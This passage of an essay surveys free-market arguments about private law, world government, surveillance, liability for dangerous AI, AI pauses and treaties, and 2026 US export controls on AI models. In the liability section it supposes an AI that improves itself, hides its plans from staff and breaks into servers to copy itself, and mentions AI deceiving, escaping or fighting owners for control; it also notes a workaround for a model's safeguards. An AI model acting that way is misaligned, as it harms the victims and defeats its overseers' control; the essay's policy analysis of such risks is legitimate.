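Libertarians also admire Iceland because a farmer could publicly leave one chieftain and join another, much as a customer changes insurers. But few people had this choice, as Gogłoza (2018) points out in *Anarchist Visions of the Medieval Icelandic Non-State Socio-Political Order*. At the start of the twelfth century, Iceland had 4,560 farmers with full rights in a population of about 60,000, or one for every 13 people. Some of the others were the farmers' wives and children, but most Icelanders were laborers and dependents in somebody's household. Adults without land had to attach themselves to a farmer, and they counted as followers of whichever chieftain he chose. Even the farmers usually had to pick a chieftain from their own quarter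 of the island.

Friedman's other cases are smaller or less independent. Amish families who dislike their congregation's rules can join another one in the same town, but they cannot escape punishment this way. If one congregation takes in someone whom another is shunning, everyone in the second shuns everyone in the first. This is very close to Hanson's rule. In Somalia, the two sides in a dispute choose a judge together, knowing that their families may start killing each other if either side rejects the verdict. According to the review, all these systems have a terrible punishment of last resort but hardly ever use it, and many of them seem to expect very little crime.

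The cases show that people can enforce law without police, at least in small societies where they expect to deal with one another again. The cases are much weaker evidence that this would work across a whole planet. Cato Unbound's *The Relevance of Anarchy, Again* (2007) summarizes a debate that year in which the Harvard economist Dani Rodrik accepted several steps in a similar argument for anarchy but objected that self-enforcing agreements "do not scale up."

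### Whether the agencies would become a state

Tyler Cowen, another economist at George Mason University, objected in *Law as a Public Good* (1992) that agencies able to cooperate well enough to keep the peace could also cooperate to become a state.

He argues that agencies could sustain a cartel, even though most cartels fail because newcomers undercut them. Suppose 20 agencies, each with costs of $100 per client per month, agree to charge $200. A newcomer can offer the same service for $120 and take their clients. But clients also need an agency whose rulings other agencies respect. If the 20 refuse to arbitrate with the newcomer, its clients cannot settle their disputes peacefully, and most people would pay an extra $80 a month to avoid that. The network that produces law can therefore shut out competitors. It can also divide up the territory, expel members who cut prices, and begin to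 collect taxes.

In *Law as a Private Good* (1994), Friedman answered that outlaw agencies would fail because customers would leave them, so the other agencies would not need to act together against them. He also expected there to be many agencies, which would make collusion hard, and thought businessmen were less hungry for power than politicians. In Liberty Fund's *Liberty Matters* discussion (2013), he added that violence between agencies is unprofitable because they have to deal with each other repeatedly. He conceded, in a passage quoted by the Libertarian Institute, that anarchist institutions "cannot guarantee that protectors will never become rulers."

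Cowen found these answers unpersuasive in *Rejoinder to David Friedman on the Economics of Anarchy*. He wrote that an outlaw agency might attract customers by promising never to hand them over for trial, and that only pressure from the whole network would reliably stop it. (But such a promise would appeal most to criminals, who are expensive clients because they keep provoking disputes.) He also thought the number of agencies mattered little compared with the number of independent bodies that can make a final decision. The United States, for example, has many police forces, but they work together.

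Caplan (1993), in *Outline of a Critique of Tyler Cowen's "Law as a Public Good"*, found a gap in this argument by distinguishing two kinds of boycott. People avoid a thief for their own sake, so nobody has to force them. But an agency that refuses to deal with a cheap, honest newcomer gives up profit for the good of the cartel, and each member would rather leave that sacrifice to the others. A network could therefore isolate criminals without being able to fix prices. Caplan and Stringham (2003), in *Networks, Law, and the Paradox of Cooperation*, later developed this into a distinction between self-enforcing cooperation and cooperation that is not self-enforcing.

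Caplan also expected the network to be weak. Most crime is local, so 20 agencies in Los Angeles would have many disputes with one another but few with agencies in Boston, and the two agencies involved could settle most disputes between themselves. Visa can discipline its member banks because they depend on its central computers, but the law agencies would share little beyond the practice of arbitration.

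Caplan's distinction explains well why high prices might not last. It is less reassuring about force, because a few agencies that had gained a military advantage would no longer depend on voluntary boycotts, and Iceland's chieftains brought their system down without fixing prices.

Hanson tried to settle the dispute in *Law as a Regulated Private Good* (2000). He agreed with Friedman that outlaw agencies would tend to lose customers, and with Caplan that the network might be weak. But he sided with Cowen on the main point, because even a small chance of severe collusion was enough to deter most people. As a compromise, he proposed letting private agencies compete under a central government that did little except defend the country and break up cartels.

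### Collusion at world scale

Today's roughly 200 countries already resemble competing agencies with no ruler above them, and they have not merged. Cowen's explanation, which Caplan quotes, is that few Americans murder Canadians, so the two governments would gain little by forming a world government to handle such cases.

This explanation implies that the pressure to merge grows with the harm that crosses borders. If a germ from one careless laboratory could kill people everywhere, countries would have much more to gain from a common authority. The dangers that worry Bostrom would therefore also make global collusion more likely.

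Caplan's distinction creates a further difficulty. Countries will avoid a partner that cheats them, but a country with careless laboratories may be an excellent trading partner. Punishing it means giving up good trade for a benefit that everyone shares, and Caplan says that kind of boycott usually needs coercion or strong ideology. A network that could enforce it against any country might also be able to enforce a cartel. The blog post *Illiberal anarchy* (2009) says a network has become a state once it can declare any agency rogue and punish every member that deals with it. A worldwide network with that power would be close to a singleton, even without a president or a capital, and people who disliked it could not move out of its reach.

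Some cases fall between these extremes. In the earlier example of disease surveillance, a country that stood to gain $12 billion would pay the whole $10 billion cost. Large countries may likewise punish a very dangerous neighbor out of self-interest, without a network to make them do it. Hanson's compromise is harder to apply worldwide, because a global regulator strong enough to break up any coalition of countries would itself be a singleton.

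### Law among unequal minds

Hanson's 2009 post *Prefer law to values* argued for relying on law with machines. He had just attended a workshop where two dozen experts mostly agreed that future robots must have the right values, and he thought they were missing the big picture. He wrote that people who had to move to another country would look for work, cheap goods and safety from thieves, and would care little about how its residents answer surveys about their values. Robots about as capable as humans, he argued, would likewise make good neighbors if they traded for what they wanted and accepted a common law. Once robots became far more capable, humans could live like retirees, as in his later em scenario, provided the robots used the same law among themselves as with humans.

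In *Might law save us from uncaring AI*, the AI researcher Katja Grace, who later co-founded AI Impacts, considered when such a law would hold. Law protects the weak when most of the powerful will side with whoever is attacked. Anyone who wants to rob a weak group then has to recruit a majority in secret, and each potential recruit has a reason to report the plot. The plotters also have to worry that they may be the next victims.

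Both of these reasons depend on how power is spread, not on human kindness. Three machines that together had more power than everyone else could conspire much more easily than thousands could. A clear line between humans and machines would also be dangerous, because everyone could guess who would take which side, and a machine that helped to rob humans would have little reason to fear being robbed next. Grace therefore thought humans would be safer among many different kinds of machines and under the same legal system as them. But a law can keep the peace among the powerful and still give everyone else far fewer rights, as happened to Iceland's laborers.

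*How do you tell what a superhuman AI's values are?* argues that people would still gain far more from an AI that wanted them to flourish than from one that merely traded with them. One of Hanson's readers pointed out that if engineers can build a robot to value obeying the law, they can presumably give it other values.

### Insurers who vouch for people

Hanson's plan for criminal law keeps a larger role for the state. In *Who Vouches For You?*, he proposes requiring everyone to have an insurer, or "voucher," that pays any criminal fine the client cannot pay. Private bounty hunters would gather the evidence and earn a reward for each conviction. The state would still define crimes, judge cases and set the fines. A longer post, *Privately Enforced & Punished Crime*, suggests coverage of at least a few million dollars per person.

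If a client has a one in 1,000 chance each year of committing a crime with a $2 million fine, the insurer expects to pay $2,000 a year. If an ankle bracelet would halve the risk, the insurer can offer the client a discount of up to $1,000 a year for wearing one. Clients could also accept curfews, let the insurer read their email, or share liability with friends. Bell describes an old precedent in which groups of ten to twelve people paid one another's fines. The em clans would also be well suited to vouch for their members.

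One reader objected that an insurer would prefer clients who are hard to convict, and might help them get away with crimes. Hanson's plan partly addresses this by charging higher fines to clients who choose more privacy. Another reader worried that poor people could not afford premiums. Hanson would allow subsidies, but also suggests that some former convicts might have to work for a while in isolated camps.

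For catastrophic crimes, vouching might leave people little freedom to choose. An insurer that had to pay for an engineered plague would want to watch every client with access to a suitable laboratory. Clients could switch insurers, but the others would face the same risk and would probably insist on similar monitoring.

### Liability for dangerous AI

Liability can also replace rules that forbid risky work in advance. In *Foom Liability*, Hanson proposed this as a compromise with people who fear "foom," the sudden AI takeover that he debated with Yudkowsky. He wanted a policy that would help a lot if the risk was high but impose little burden if it was low.

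The proposal would make AI owners liable for certain harms however careful they had been, a standard called strict liability that courts already apply to dynamite and pet tigers. Owners would owe extra damages when an accident resembled the start of a takeover, and they would need insurance so that they could pay. Hanson reasoned that for every AI that killed everyone there would probably be many near misses, such as an AI that tried to escape but failed. Owners who worked to avoid near misses would also make the worst case less likely.

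He gave a formula for the damages:

D = (M + H) × Fᴺ

H is the harm to the victims, and M and F are numbers lawmakers would choose. N is how many of eight conditions contributed to the harm: the AI was improving itself, acted as an agent, had a wide range of tasks, deceived people on purpose, had negligent monitors, changed its values greatly, fought its owners for control, or stole other people's property.

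Suppose a company tells an AI to improve its own code. The AI starts to act as an agent, hides its plans from inattentive staff, and breaks into other companies' servers to run more copies of itself. The victims lose $10 million. Five conditions apply, so if M is $10 million and F is 2, the company owes ($10 million + $10 million) × 2⁵, or $640 million. The table shows how strongly this amount depends on F.

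| Conditions that apply | Damages if F = 2 | Damages if F = 3 |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | $20 million | $20 million |
| 2 | $80 million | $180 million |
| 5 | $640 million | $4.9 billion |
| 8 | $5.1 billion | $131 billion |

M matters most when the harm is small. If the same AI had done only $10,000 of damage, the company would still owe about $320 million. Some harm is still required. When a reader asked what would count as a near miss, Hanson answered that an AI must have hurt someone its owner had a duty not to hurt, and that at least one of the eight conditions must have been present. He later added that much of the money should go to a broader group than the victims.

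Insurance matters because a company cannot lose more than it has. If a laboratory has $2 billion in assets and a 2 percent chance each year of owing $50 billion, its expected loss without insurance is only $40 million a year, and a safety measure that halved the risk would save it just $20 million. With full insurance, a fair premium would be $1 billion a year, and the same measure would save $500 million. If the measure costs $100 million a year, only the insured laboratory has a financial reason to adopt it.

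The blogger Peter McCluskey responded with his own post, also called *Foom liability*. He wanted the most ambitious laboratories to carry insurance for $10 billion to $100 billion of damage. At first he thought this would amount to a near-total ban, but he came to prefer it to a ban or a pause. He argued that whoever had to pay would study the risks more carefully than politicians or industry committees, and that incumbents would find the rule harder to exploit.

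He was not very hopeful, even if countries agreed to require such liability. He gave a 55 percent chance to a leaky ban, in which laboratories postpone risky training while clever startups find ways around the definition of risky software. He gave 20 percent to no real effect, 10 percent to an oligopoly of a few rich companies, and 5 percent to a permanent ban. He gave only 10 percent to the outcome he wanted, in which insurers at first ask for more than $10 billion, sell a first policy for $5 billion a year later, and charge $3 billion once laboratories have become safer. He guessed that the requirement had a 5 percent chance of producing an important safety benefit, which he still considered a great deal.

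Legal writers have since taken up parts of the idea. *Insuring emerging risks* (2025) recommends strict liability for some AI harms in the United States, compulsory insurance for certain uses, and larger punitive damages to address uninsurable disasters. An article in The ALI Adviser warns that wider strict liability would substantially raise the cost of compensating injured people through insurance.

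A more serious objection, which Ramakrishnan makes in the *Yale Journal on Regulation*, is that the threat of lawsuits discourages AI companies from investigating and disclosing the risks of their own systems, although society depends on them to find those risks. Under Hanson's formula, a company that discovered a deceptive AI after a small accident might lose hundreds of millions of dollars by reporting it. Bounties could offset this deterrent. *Extinction Bounties*, which builds on Hanson's insured fines, points to American programs that already reward whistleblowers for exposing fraud.

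### Disasters too large to insure

Insurers also have limited assets. An insurer with $200 billion loses the same amount in a $200 billion disaster as in a $10 trillion one, so it has no financial reason to care about the difference. After an extinction, nobody is left to sue.

Hanson proposes charging for near misses, but the charges would have to be enormous. If each of eight billion lives is worth $10 million, extinction would cost $80 quadrillion, even without counting future generations. Suppose there are 100 near misses for every extinction, and that safety measures reduce both in the same proportion. To make owners take full account of the risk, the average near miss would have to cost them $800 trillion, several times what the world produces in a year. A $100 billion penalty would be enough only if there were 800,000 near misses for every extinction.

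McCluskey guessed that liability would provide about a tenth of the ideal incentive. On these figures even that is optimistic, since reaching a tenth would take 80,000 near misses per extinction. But he did not think the incentive had to cover the whole loss, because a laboratory's owners would die along with everyone else. He worried more about an overconfident company that would never believe it had a 5 percent chance of killing everyone than about one that knew it did. The overconfident company might still take precautions if its insurer saw a 5 percent chance that its AI would start a minor war.

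Punishing near misses works only if dangerous systems cause smaller accidents first. Noema's *Your AI breaks it you buy it* describes an AI that serves its users faithfully until it has a chance to break free of human control. Courts would have no near misses to punish before then. Liability also does little to deter a person who wants to cause a catastrophe, although an insurer might refuse to cover him.

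Hanson quotes Yudkowsky as saying he could see the policy helping if it were enforced worldwide. McCluskey also thought the policy would need an international agreement to address the risks that worried him most, and he expected some countries to tolerate insurers that could not pay claims. A country could gain by attracting laboratories with cheap, worthless insurance while the rest of the world shared the danger. Other countries could refuse to buy AI services from those laboratories, much as Ben's neighbors would refuse to deal with him, but a boycott would not protect against a system that escaped before it went on sale.

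## Free-market replies to global surveillance and AI pauses

Liability makes people pay after an accident or a near miss. Governments that want to act earlier can monitor people, license dangerous work or ban it. Free-market writers have objected to all three, first in reply to proposals for world government and worldwide surveillance, and since 2023 mostly in arguments about AI.

### A government nobody can leave

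Ilya Somin, a law professor at George Mason University, favors free trade and mostly open borders, and considers nationalism one of the greatest evils of the modern world. He opposes world government for much the same reasons. In *A Cosmopolitan Case Against World Government* (2017), he argues that people have more political freedom when they can move to another country than when they can only vote. A single vote almost never changes who governs, but a family that emigrates changes its government at once and so has a strong reason to find out which countries are well run. A world government would take away this freedom because nobody could emigrate from it.

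Somin also expects voters to know even less about a world government than they know about their own. Economists call this kind of ignorance rational, because a person whose vote will almost certainly not decide the election gains little by studying policy. The size of a world electorate would add little to the problem, since someone with a one in 50 million chance of deciding a national election already has almost as little selfish reason to study as someone with a chance of one in five billion. Somin's stronger point is that Americans would have to judge policies for China, and Chinese voters policies for America, which would be hard even for people who tried.

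The worst danger on his list is that a democratic world government would become a dictatorship. He supposes that the chance is 1 percent a year and says that this adds up to 37 percent over a century. He has mixed up two numbers. The chance that the government *stays* democratic for a hundred years is

0.99¹⁰⁰ ≈ 0.37

so the chance that it becomes a dictatorship is 63 percent. He made the same slip in a later version for the Cato Institute, a libertarian research organization in Washington.

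The correct figure helps his argument, but the 1 percent rate is only an illustration. Somin thinks the real rate might be higher, since most of the world's people have little experience of stable democracy. His calculation also leaves out the chance that democracy returns. If that chance were 2 percent a year, the world would spend about a third of its time under dictatorship in the long run. That would be terrible, but not obviously worse than the present, when billions of people live under dictators. Somin therefore needs Caplan's argument, which he cites, that a world tyranny would be unusually hard to end. He guesses that, under a world government, the chance of global totalitarianism within a century or two is far less than 50 percent.

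Somin grants that a world government might also make migration easier by removing border controls. This concession is bigger than he makes it sound, because fewer than one person in 25 now lives outside their country of birth, and most people under the worst governments have no legal way to settle in a better one. He answers that many governments restrict movement inside their own territory, so a world government might too, and that countries can admit more immigrants without uniting.

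According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *World Government*, modern supporters mostly want gradual reform of global institutions, perhaps leading to a federation, and few want to dismantle the system of states. Somin doubts that a federation would stay loose, because central governments in the United States, Canada and Australia have gained power over time, especially in crises. On his blog, The Volokh Conspiracy, he adds that strong "global governance" carries the same risks as a world state, though to a lesser degree. Another essay for the World Government Research Network, which published Somin's original article, describes fears for freedom as reasonable but the critics' case as inconclusive.

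Somin proposes instead that a few large countries reach agreements among themselves. Each knows that the arrangement will collapse if it drops out, so none can leave the work to the others. The United States, the European Union, India, Japan and China emit most of the world's greenhouse gases and could cut the total sharply even if everyone else did nothing. The version for the Cato Institute adds the example of the Montreal Protocol of 1987, which curbed the pollution that was damaging the ozone layer. Somin also likes that bad agreements can fail. He considers a 15 percent minimum tax on multinational companies harmful. About 140 governments have endorsed it, but without a world government many of them will probably never enact it.

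This works for climate change because a partial agreement gives a partial benefit. If the major powers emit 70 percent of greenhouse gases and halve their emissions, the total falls by 35 percent. It works much less well against individuals who can cause mass destruction. In the earlier illustration, a billion people had the means to destroy a city and the world could expect ten attacks a year. If the major powers governed 70 percent of those people and stopped all of them, the world could still expect three attacks a year, and the chance of a year without any would be about 5 percent.

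### Global threats and separate countries

In *The Tower of Babel Revisited*, Lerner (2018) questions whether a global threat requires a global authority, and thinks the inference rests on little more than the repetition of the word "global."

Lerner compares plans for global governance with the Tower of Babel. In the story, the survivors of the Flood want to be safe from the next disaster, so they stay together and build a tower to the heavens. God gives them different languages, and they scatter. Lerner takes the story to mean that humanity is better off divided, though most modern readers find God's response petty. He also cites the ancient historian Josephus, who wrote that King Nimrod led the project and turned his government into a tyranny.

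Lerner's argument is persuasive for dangers that any one capable country can stop, such as an asteroid. If three countries each have an independent 80 percent chance of deflecting it, the chance that all three fail is 0.2³, or less than 1 percent, compared with 20 percent for a single program. NASA changed the orbit of a small asteroid in 2022 without help from a world authority. The argument is much less persuasive for disasters that one country's carelessness can cause, such as the release of a deadly virus from a laboratory, because each additional country that handles the virus adds to the risk.

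He also argues that national governments are more accountable than loose global institutions. Accountability gives a government good reason to protect its own citizens, but voters rarely punish it for risks it imposes on foreigners. Finally, much like Caplan, he fears a world ruler with modern technology and "a crusading faith to save Mankind" more than he fears any single country.

### Hanson on extreme cases

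In his 2018 reply, Hanson objected that Bostrom had written too little about the drawbacks of surveillance and global governance. He argued that because Bostrom had looked for unnoticed benefits of governance, someone should look just as hard for unnoticed drawbacks. He offered two that he had recently described, rot and collective suicide. He otherwise praised Bostrom highly, though he doubted that small groups were becoming more destructive.

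Hanson also warned that "bad cases make bad law." Lawyers say that courts should not design general rules around extreme cases, and he thinks the same may be true of policy about the future. It may be very hard to weigh an unlikely disaster that more governance would prevent against one that it would cause. Suppose we estimate that each has a chance of one in a thousand and both would be equally bad, so they cancel out. If each estimate could be ten times too high or too low, the true ratio could be anywhere from 1:100 to 100:1, which makes the comparison almost useless.

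The extreme cases may account for most of the expected harm, so ignoring them does not solve the problem. A one in a thousand yearly chance of killing all eight billion people amounts to eight million expected deaths a year, several times the number of road deaths. Extinction would also leave nobody to correct a bad policy in the way that a court can later correct a bad rule.

Hanson briefly cites nanotechnology as an extreme scenario that governments handled badly. In 1986 the engineer Eric Drexler warned that self-replicating machines might consume the biosphere, the same danger Bostrom later used in his argument about holdout countries. When the United States began a large nanotechnology program in the early 2000s, most of the money went to areas such as new materials and electronics, and some prominent scientists dismissed Drexler's machines as impossible. The machines have not appeared,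 so the neglect may have done no harm. But a government that judges extreme risks poorly could as easily fail to prevent a real one as overreact to an imaginary one.

Hanson concluded that the priority should be better governance, so that people can have more of its benefits and fewer of its costs. (He had not yet begun to worry that a world government might be too competent.)

### Can faster progress make us safer?

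In 2022 Maxwell Tabarrok, who writes about the economics of progress, published a much longer reply defending political liberty and technological progress whether or not Bostrom's hypothesis is true. If it is false, he argued, no future invention will destroy civilization by default, so the excellent average record of past inventions is a fair guide to future ones, and the case for leaving people free to invent is stronger than ever.

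He thinks fast progress may still be the safest course even if the hypothesis is true, because one invention can neutralize another. Cheap vaccines, better masks or stronger immune systems could defeat an engineered virus. Even the easily made nuclear bombs Bostrom imagines would do less damage if people had blast-resistant buildings and could afford to live far apart. The danger is that a harmful invention will arrive before the defense against it.

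Tabarrok therefore wants more people drawing from Bostrom's urn at once. Suppose the urn holds N balls, one of them a dangerous invention and another its antidote, and people draw m balls at a time. The antidote arrives in time if it comes out before the dangerous ball or in the same handful. The chance of this is

½ + ½ × (m − 1)/(N − 1)

With 100 balls, drawing one at a time gives a 50 percent chance of safety, and drawing ten at a time gives about 55 percent. So he is right that wider progress helps, but it doesn't help much if there are many dangers and each would be fatal at once. With ten pairs of dangers and antidotes, the chance that every antidote arrives in time rises from roughly 0.1 percent to 0.2 percent.

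Faster research matters more if civilization can survive for a while without a defense. Suppose a new weapon has a 1 percent chance of causing disaster each year until a defense appears 40 years later. The total risk is 33 percent. If research goes twice as fast, the defense appears after 20 years and the total risk falls to 18 percent.

One critic replied that a terrorist has to release a virus only once, while a vaccine, once discovered, must still reach billions of people. Tabarrok answered that the outcome depends on relative cost: if it costs $5 to infect someone, a $1 vaccine or a 50-cent mask might be enough. This seems wrong for the worst cases, because a contagious virus costs its maker nothing for each additional victim. Faster research also does not necessarily speed up manufacturing and delivery.

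Tabarrok also considered how much past inventions reveal about future risk. People may have made up to a billion inventions and discoveries without destroying civilization. There would be about an even chance of that record if every batch of 100,000 carried a 0.007 percent risk of catastrophe. He calculates that people might make three billion inventions a year by 2200. At the same level of risk, the chance of surviving a single year would then be about 12 percent. The true risk could be far lower, or zero, but the record so far does not prove that it is.

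### Would a surveillance state reduce the total risk?

Tabarrok also thinks that a world surveillance state would create more danger than it removed. To protect humanity for centuries, it would have to stay in power for centuries, so it would suppress dissent and any invention, even a harmless one, that threatened its officials. If 15 percent of the population strongly resisted and the state killed them, the deaths would meet Bostrom's threshold for the devastation of civilization. The state would want nuclear weapons to use against breakaway regions and AI powerful enough to watch everybody. It would have little reason to let anyone else develop defenses.

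His best argument is that governments often have the power to solve a problem and still make it worse. A country can tax carbon within its own borders without anyone's permission, but few do so nationally, and most subsidize farming or fossil fuels, largely because of the lobbying that public choice economists describe. A world government would have the same incentives. Rulers do have a personal reason to prevent extinction, since it would kill them too, but they have much less reason to prevent a plague they expect to survive in a bunker.

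Surveillance would also have to be extremely accurate. Suppose 1,000 of the world's eight billion people are planning mass murder, and a system detects 99 percent of them but wrongly flags one innocent person in a thousand. It will flag 990 plotters and about eight million innocent people, so only about one suspect in 8,000 is guilty. Bostrom would have human officers check suspicious scenes, but they would have to clear millions of people without missing any plotters, and some plotters might apply to become officers.

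Several readers complained that Tabarrok attributes to Bostrom a recommendation that Bostrom only analyzes. Tabarrok admitted that some of his wording was sloppy, but pointed out that Bostrom writes in his policy section that a general ability to handle such inventions would require constant worldwide surveillance. He argued that this amounts to a recommendation if one assumes such inventions exist.

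The readers are right about what Bostrom recommends. Tabarrok made a stronger argument when he said that surveillance is necessary only if the definition makes it necessary. An invention that vaccines and masks could defeat does not devastate civilization by default, so it is not one of Bostrom's black balls. The important question is then how likely somebody is to invent a weapon that no such defense can stop.

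Another reader suggested that strong surveillance could be limited to the most dangerous period. Tabarrok replied that this requires a reliable way to take the powers back afterward, and that Bostrom does not offer one.

### The 2023 debate on pausing AI

The same disagreement over temporary measures came up in March 2023, when the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit concerned with dangerous technologies, published an open letter about AI. The signatories, who eventually numbered more than 27,000, asked all AI laboratories to pause training systems more powerful than GPT-4 for at least six months. Jaan Tallinn, an investor who helped develop Skype and co-founded the institute, then debated Hanson on a livestream hosted by the libertarian magazine Reason, which published the audio as *Jaan Tallinn and Robin Hanson*.

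Tallinn feared that the competition to build advanced AI was becoming a "suicide race", the term used in London Futurists' *The AI suicide race, with Jaan Tallinn*. The logic is the same as in Bostrom's arms race, but with laboratories competing instead of countries.

Hanson thought much of the anxiety was a general "future fear." In a post quoted in Reason's *Is It Time To Hit 'Pause' on Artificial Intelligence Research?*, he wrote that most people have always disliked change and would probably have voted against most of the changes that have happened. He gave the example of nuclear energy, saying that fifty years ago the public thought it could see a nuclear future unusually clearly and "basically voted no."

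People who want a pause draw a different lesson from nuclear power. According to *Pause For Thought*, a survey of the debate published on the blog Astral Codex Ten, they reply to libertarians that regulation errs in a predictable direction, usually preventing the bad thing but also many good ones. Its evidence is the claim that the United States has had no major nuclear accident since it created the Nuclear Regulatory Commission in 1975. That is true only if the partial meltdown at Three Mile Island in 1979, which killed nobody, does not count as major.

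Whether a pause is worthwhile depends heavily on how long it lasts. Suppose AI would eventually prevent ten million deaths a year. A six-month delay would then lead to five million more deaths, about 0.06 percent of the world's population. Counting only people now alive, the delay would be worthwhile if it reduced the risk of extinction by more than 0.06 percentage points, which is possible even if the total risk is a little below 1 percent, as Hanson thinks. A fifty-year delay would lead to 500 million more deaths and would have to reduce the risk by more than 6 points. Hanson doesn't think the total risk is that high. If he is right that a pause would hold AI back for decades, as happened with nuclear power, his low estimate of the risk is enough to reject it.

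*Despite the risks, this is the best chance to jump*, by the pseudonymous wolajacy (2026), argues that AI progress depends on continued investment, which would be hard to restart after a pause. This is plausible for a long pause, but less so for a brief one that investors know will end.

### Treaties against superintelligence

By 2026 campaigners had much more detailed plans. Axios' *First look* (2026) reported on an essay in which the forecaster Daniel Kokotajlo and his co-authors call for a "verified slowdown" that includes the United States and China. Several companies in several countries would develop AI slowly, and outsiders could inspect everything except the trained models.

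Scher, Abecassis and Barnett (2026) go further in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*. Their treaty would limit how much computation anyone could use to train a model, track AI chips so that inspectors could check compliance, and ban research that brings the world closer to superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than people. They think the treaty would be technically sufficient if countries adopted it today, but concede that the political will does not exist. According to the Machine Intelligence Research Institute's *Summary* of the agreement, countries could use sanctions to stop others from building superintelligence and, if everything else failed, narrow cyber or military attacks on the facilities. Bostrom reached the same conclusion about holdouts in 2002.

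Browne (2026), a former British defense secretary, and Miotti (2026), in *We Need an International Treaty to Ban Superintelligence*, argue that all governments should be able to agree on a ban on superintelligence because none has an interest in a technology that nobody can control. If every government were convinced that superintelligence would destroy whoever built it, there would be little need for a treaty, but some may believe they could control it. If 20 governments and companies could build it, and each had an independent 5 percent chance of wrongly deciding that it was safe, the chance that at least one would go ahead is 1 − 0.95²⁰, or about 64 percent. A shared interest in survival would not prevent that mistake, so a treaty would need inspections and some way to enforce them.

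Free-market writers doubt that governments could manage global surveillance or an AI pause. In September 2026 Dario Amodei, head of the AI company Anthropic, proposed a coordinated slowdown, with outside evaluators working inside AI companies and perhaps a global body to set standards for testing American and Chinese models. Tosin Akintola criticized the plan in Reason's *AI executives want international regulation. They could just slow down themselves* (2026). Amodei admits that it would be hard to verify that neither country was hiding models. He compares the evaluators to bank examiners, but those are federal employees, and Akintola finds it hard to imagine a politically neutral agency in Washington. Akintola also warns that lawmakers will want more power than the companies intend to give them. The AI Kill Switch Act, a bill in Congress, would let the secretary of homeland security slow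 or shut down AI systems that the government considers powerful.

Akintola's suggestion that the companies slow down has some support among people who worry about AI. Irving (2026), in *Against strawmanning unilateral pauses*, proposes that one leading company stop its research on more capable models, move the staff to safety and products, and resume if its competitors do not follow. This plan needs no central authority, and the company would risk only a few months of its lead. But it is uncertain whether any rivals would follow, and the plan would not stop a company or country that does not want to pause.

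Matthew Petti argues in Reason's *The 'AI safety' movement is making AI less safe* (2026) that fear of AI leads to decisions that make AI more secretive and more concentrated. Licensing can have this effect. If approval costs $50 million, a company with $50 billion in annual revenue spends 0.1% of it, while a startup with $50 million spends a full year's revenue. A market with only a few companies is easier to inspect, but also easier for one company to dominate. Cato's Huddleston argues in *No, AI Is Not About to End the World* (2026) that there are better ways to handle the risks than shutting down innovation. Robby Soave agrees that the doomsayers are mistaken, but in Reason's *AI doom is misguided, not a psyop* (2026) he tells his own side to avoid paranoia and bad faith.

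### What happened when Washington intervened

Free-market writers predict that emergency powers will spread beyond their original purpose. An order President Trump signed on June 2, 2026, gave them a test case by creating a voluntary testing system for the most capable AI models. Reddy explains in *A Voluntary Licensing Framework for Frontier AI* that security agencies would develop a classified test of how well models can hack, and companies could ask whether an unreleased model qualified for the program. According to the NYU Stern Center for Business and Human Rights' *Trump Drew the Right Map for AI Oversight*, the order says that it authorizes no "mandatory governmental licensing, preclearance, or permitting."

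Ten days later the Commerce Department used its power over exports to bar foreign nationals from two Anthropic models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5. The ban applied even to foreigners living in the United States and to Anthropic's foreign employees. In response, Anthropic shut off access for everyone. Frazier (2026), in *Trump Administration Veers from the Rule of Law*, writes that the ban followed evidence that a narrow workaround for Fable's safeguards let users obtain information about security weaknesses. A cybersecurity executive said such information was far more useful to defenders than to attackers.

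On June 26 OpenAI confirmed that, under government pressure, it would at first offer its new GPT-5.6 models only to a limited number of vetted organizations, according to Stratfor's *From Laissez-Faire to Licensing* (2026). Four days later the Commerce Department lifted the controls on Anthropic's models, as Chatham House's *The US government's latest U-turn on Anthropic's Mythos sends mixed signals* (2026) reports. In early August the administration reportedly finished its voluntary framework but did not make it public. The Center for American Progress' *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System* calls the framework voluntary in name only.

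Control therefore spread from one company to another within two weeks, without a vote in Congress. The legal tool had also grown over time. According to the Atlantic Council's *The Fable 5 shutdown and the troubling precedent it sets*, the export office had long restricted encryption and military software and had later extended its rules to sellers of surveillance tools. This fits the libertarian prediction well, because the government used an old power for a new purpose in an emergency, and a program that officials had promised would be voluntary became hard to refuse.

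But the ban lasted less than three weeks, and the White House called it "a last resort," as the Center for European Policy Analysis (CEPA) notes. Foreign competition may have helped to end it. Dean Ball, a former AI adviser to Trump, complained in Axios' *Trump's AI export strategy runs into Trump's export controls* (2026) that the government had arbitrarily removed America's best models from foreign use, and Stratfor warned that such controls could help Chinese rivals sell their own. If officials relented because customers could turn to foreign rivals, then exit restrained them as the economists say it should, and a world authority would have faced no such pressure. The public evidence doesn't show why they relented, though, and Anthropic had also negotiated with them and brought Fable back with tighter safeguards.

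The administration's motives make the case harder to interpret. It had earlier imposed sanctions on Anthropic after the company refused to let the Pentagon use its models for fully autonomous weapons and for spying on Americans. The Electronic Frontier Foundation (EFF) calls the sanctions retaliation, and a court temporarily blocked them. Transformer's *Washington made a frontier AI model disappear* suggests that the export ban had more to do with this feud than with fear of the model. If so, the ban is better evidence that politicians will abuse such powers than that sincere safety measures tend to grow. It also shows how much central power already exists without a world government, since one government's order to one company cut off users everywhere.

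### Controls that free-market writers accept

Cato's writers attacked the ban without arguing that government must never stop a dangerous model. Londoño (2026), in *The White House's Approach to Frontier AI*, calls the new system a disguised licensing system, possibly worse than an "FDA for AI," which would approve models as the Food and Drug Administration approves medicines. He thinks companies would capture such an agency and politicians would use it against their enemies, but if Congress created it, it would at least have to publish its reasons, hear appeals and stay within its legal powers. He wants Congress to pass a law that covers only significant risks and sets clear limits on regulators.

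Frazier also wants Congress to act. He judges the ban by three principles: people should know the rules, know them in advance, and face only officials with clear legal authority. He adds that similar cases should be treated the same way, which would mean restricting other companies' models with similar hacking abilities. He approvingly quotes Anthropic's own statement that the government should be able to block unsafe releases through a fair and transparent legal process. The James Madison Institute, a free-market group in Florida, prefers voluntary testing by a Commerce Department office, which Anthropic and OpenAI have allowed since 2024.

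Tabarrok, too, accepts some international monitoring of nuclear technology, and Somin accepts treaties among major powers. They disagree with advocates of an AI treaty more about how much power an agreement can safely give governments than about whether governments may ever intervene.

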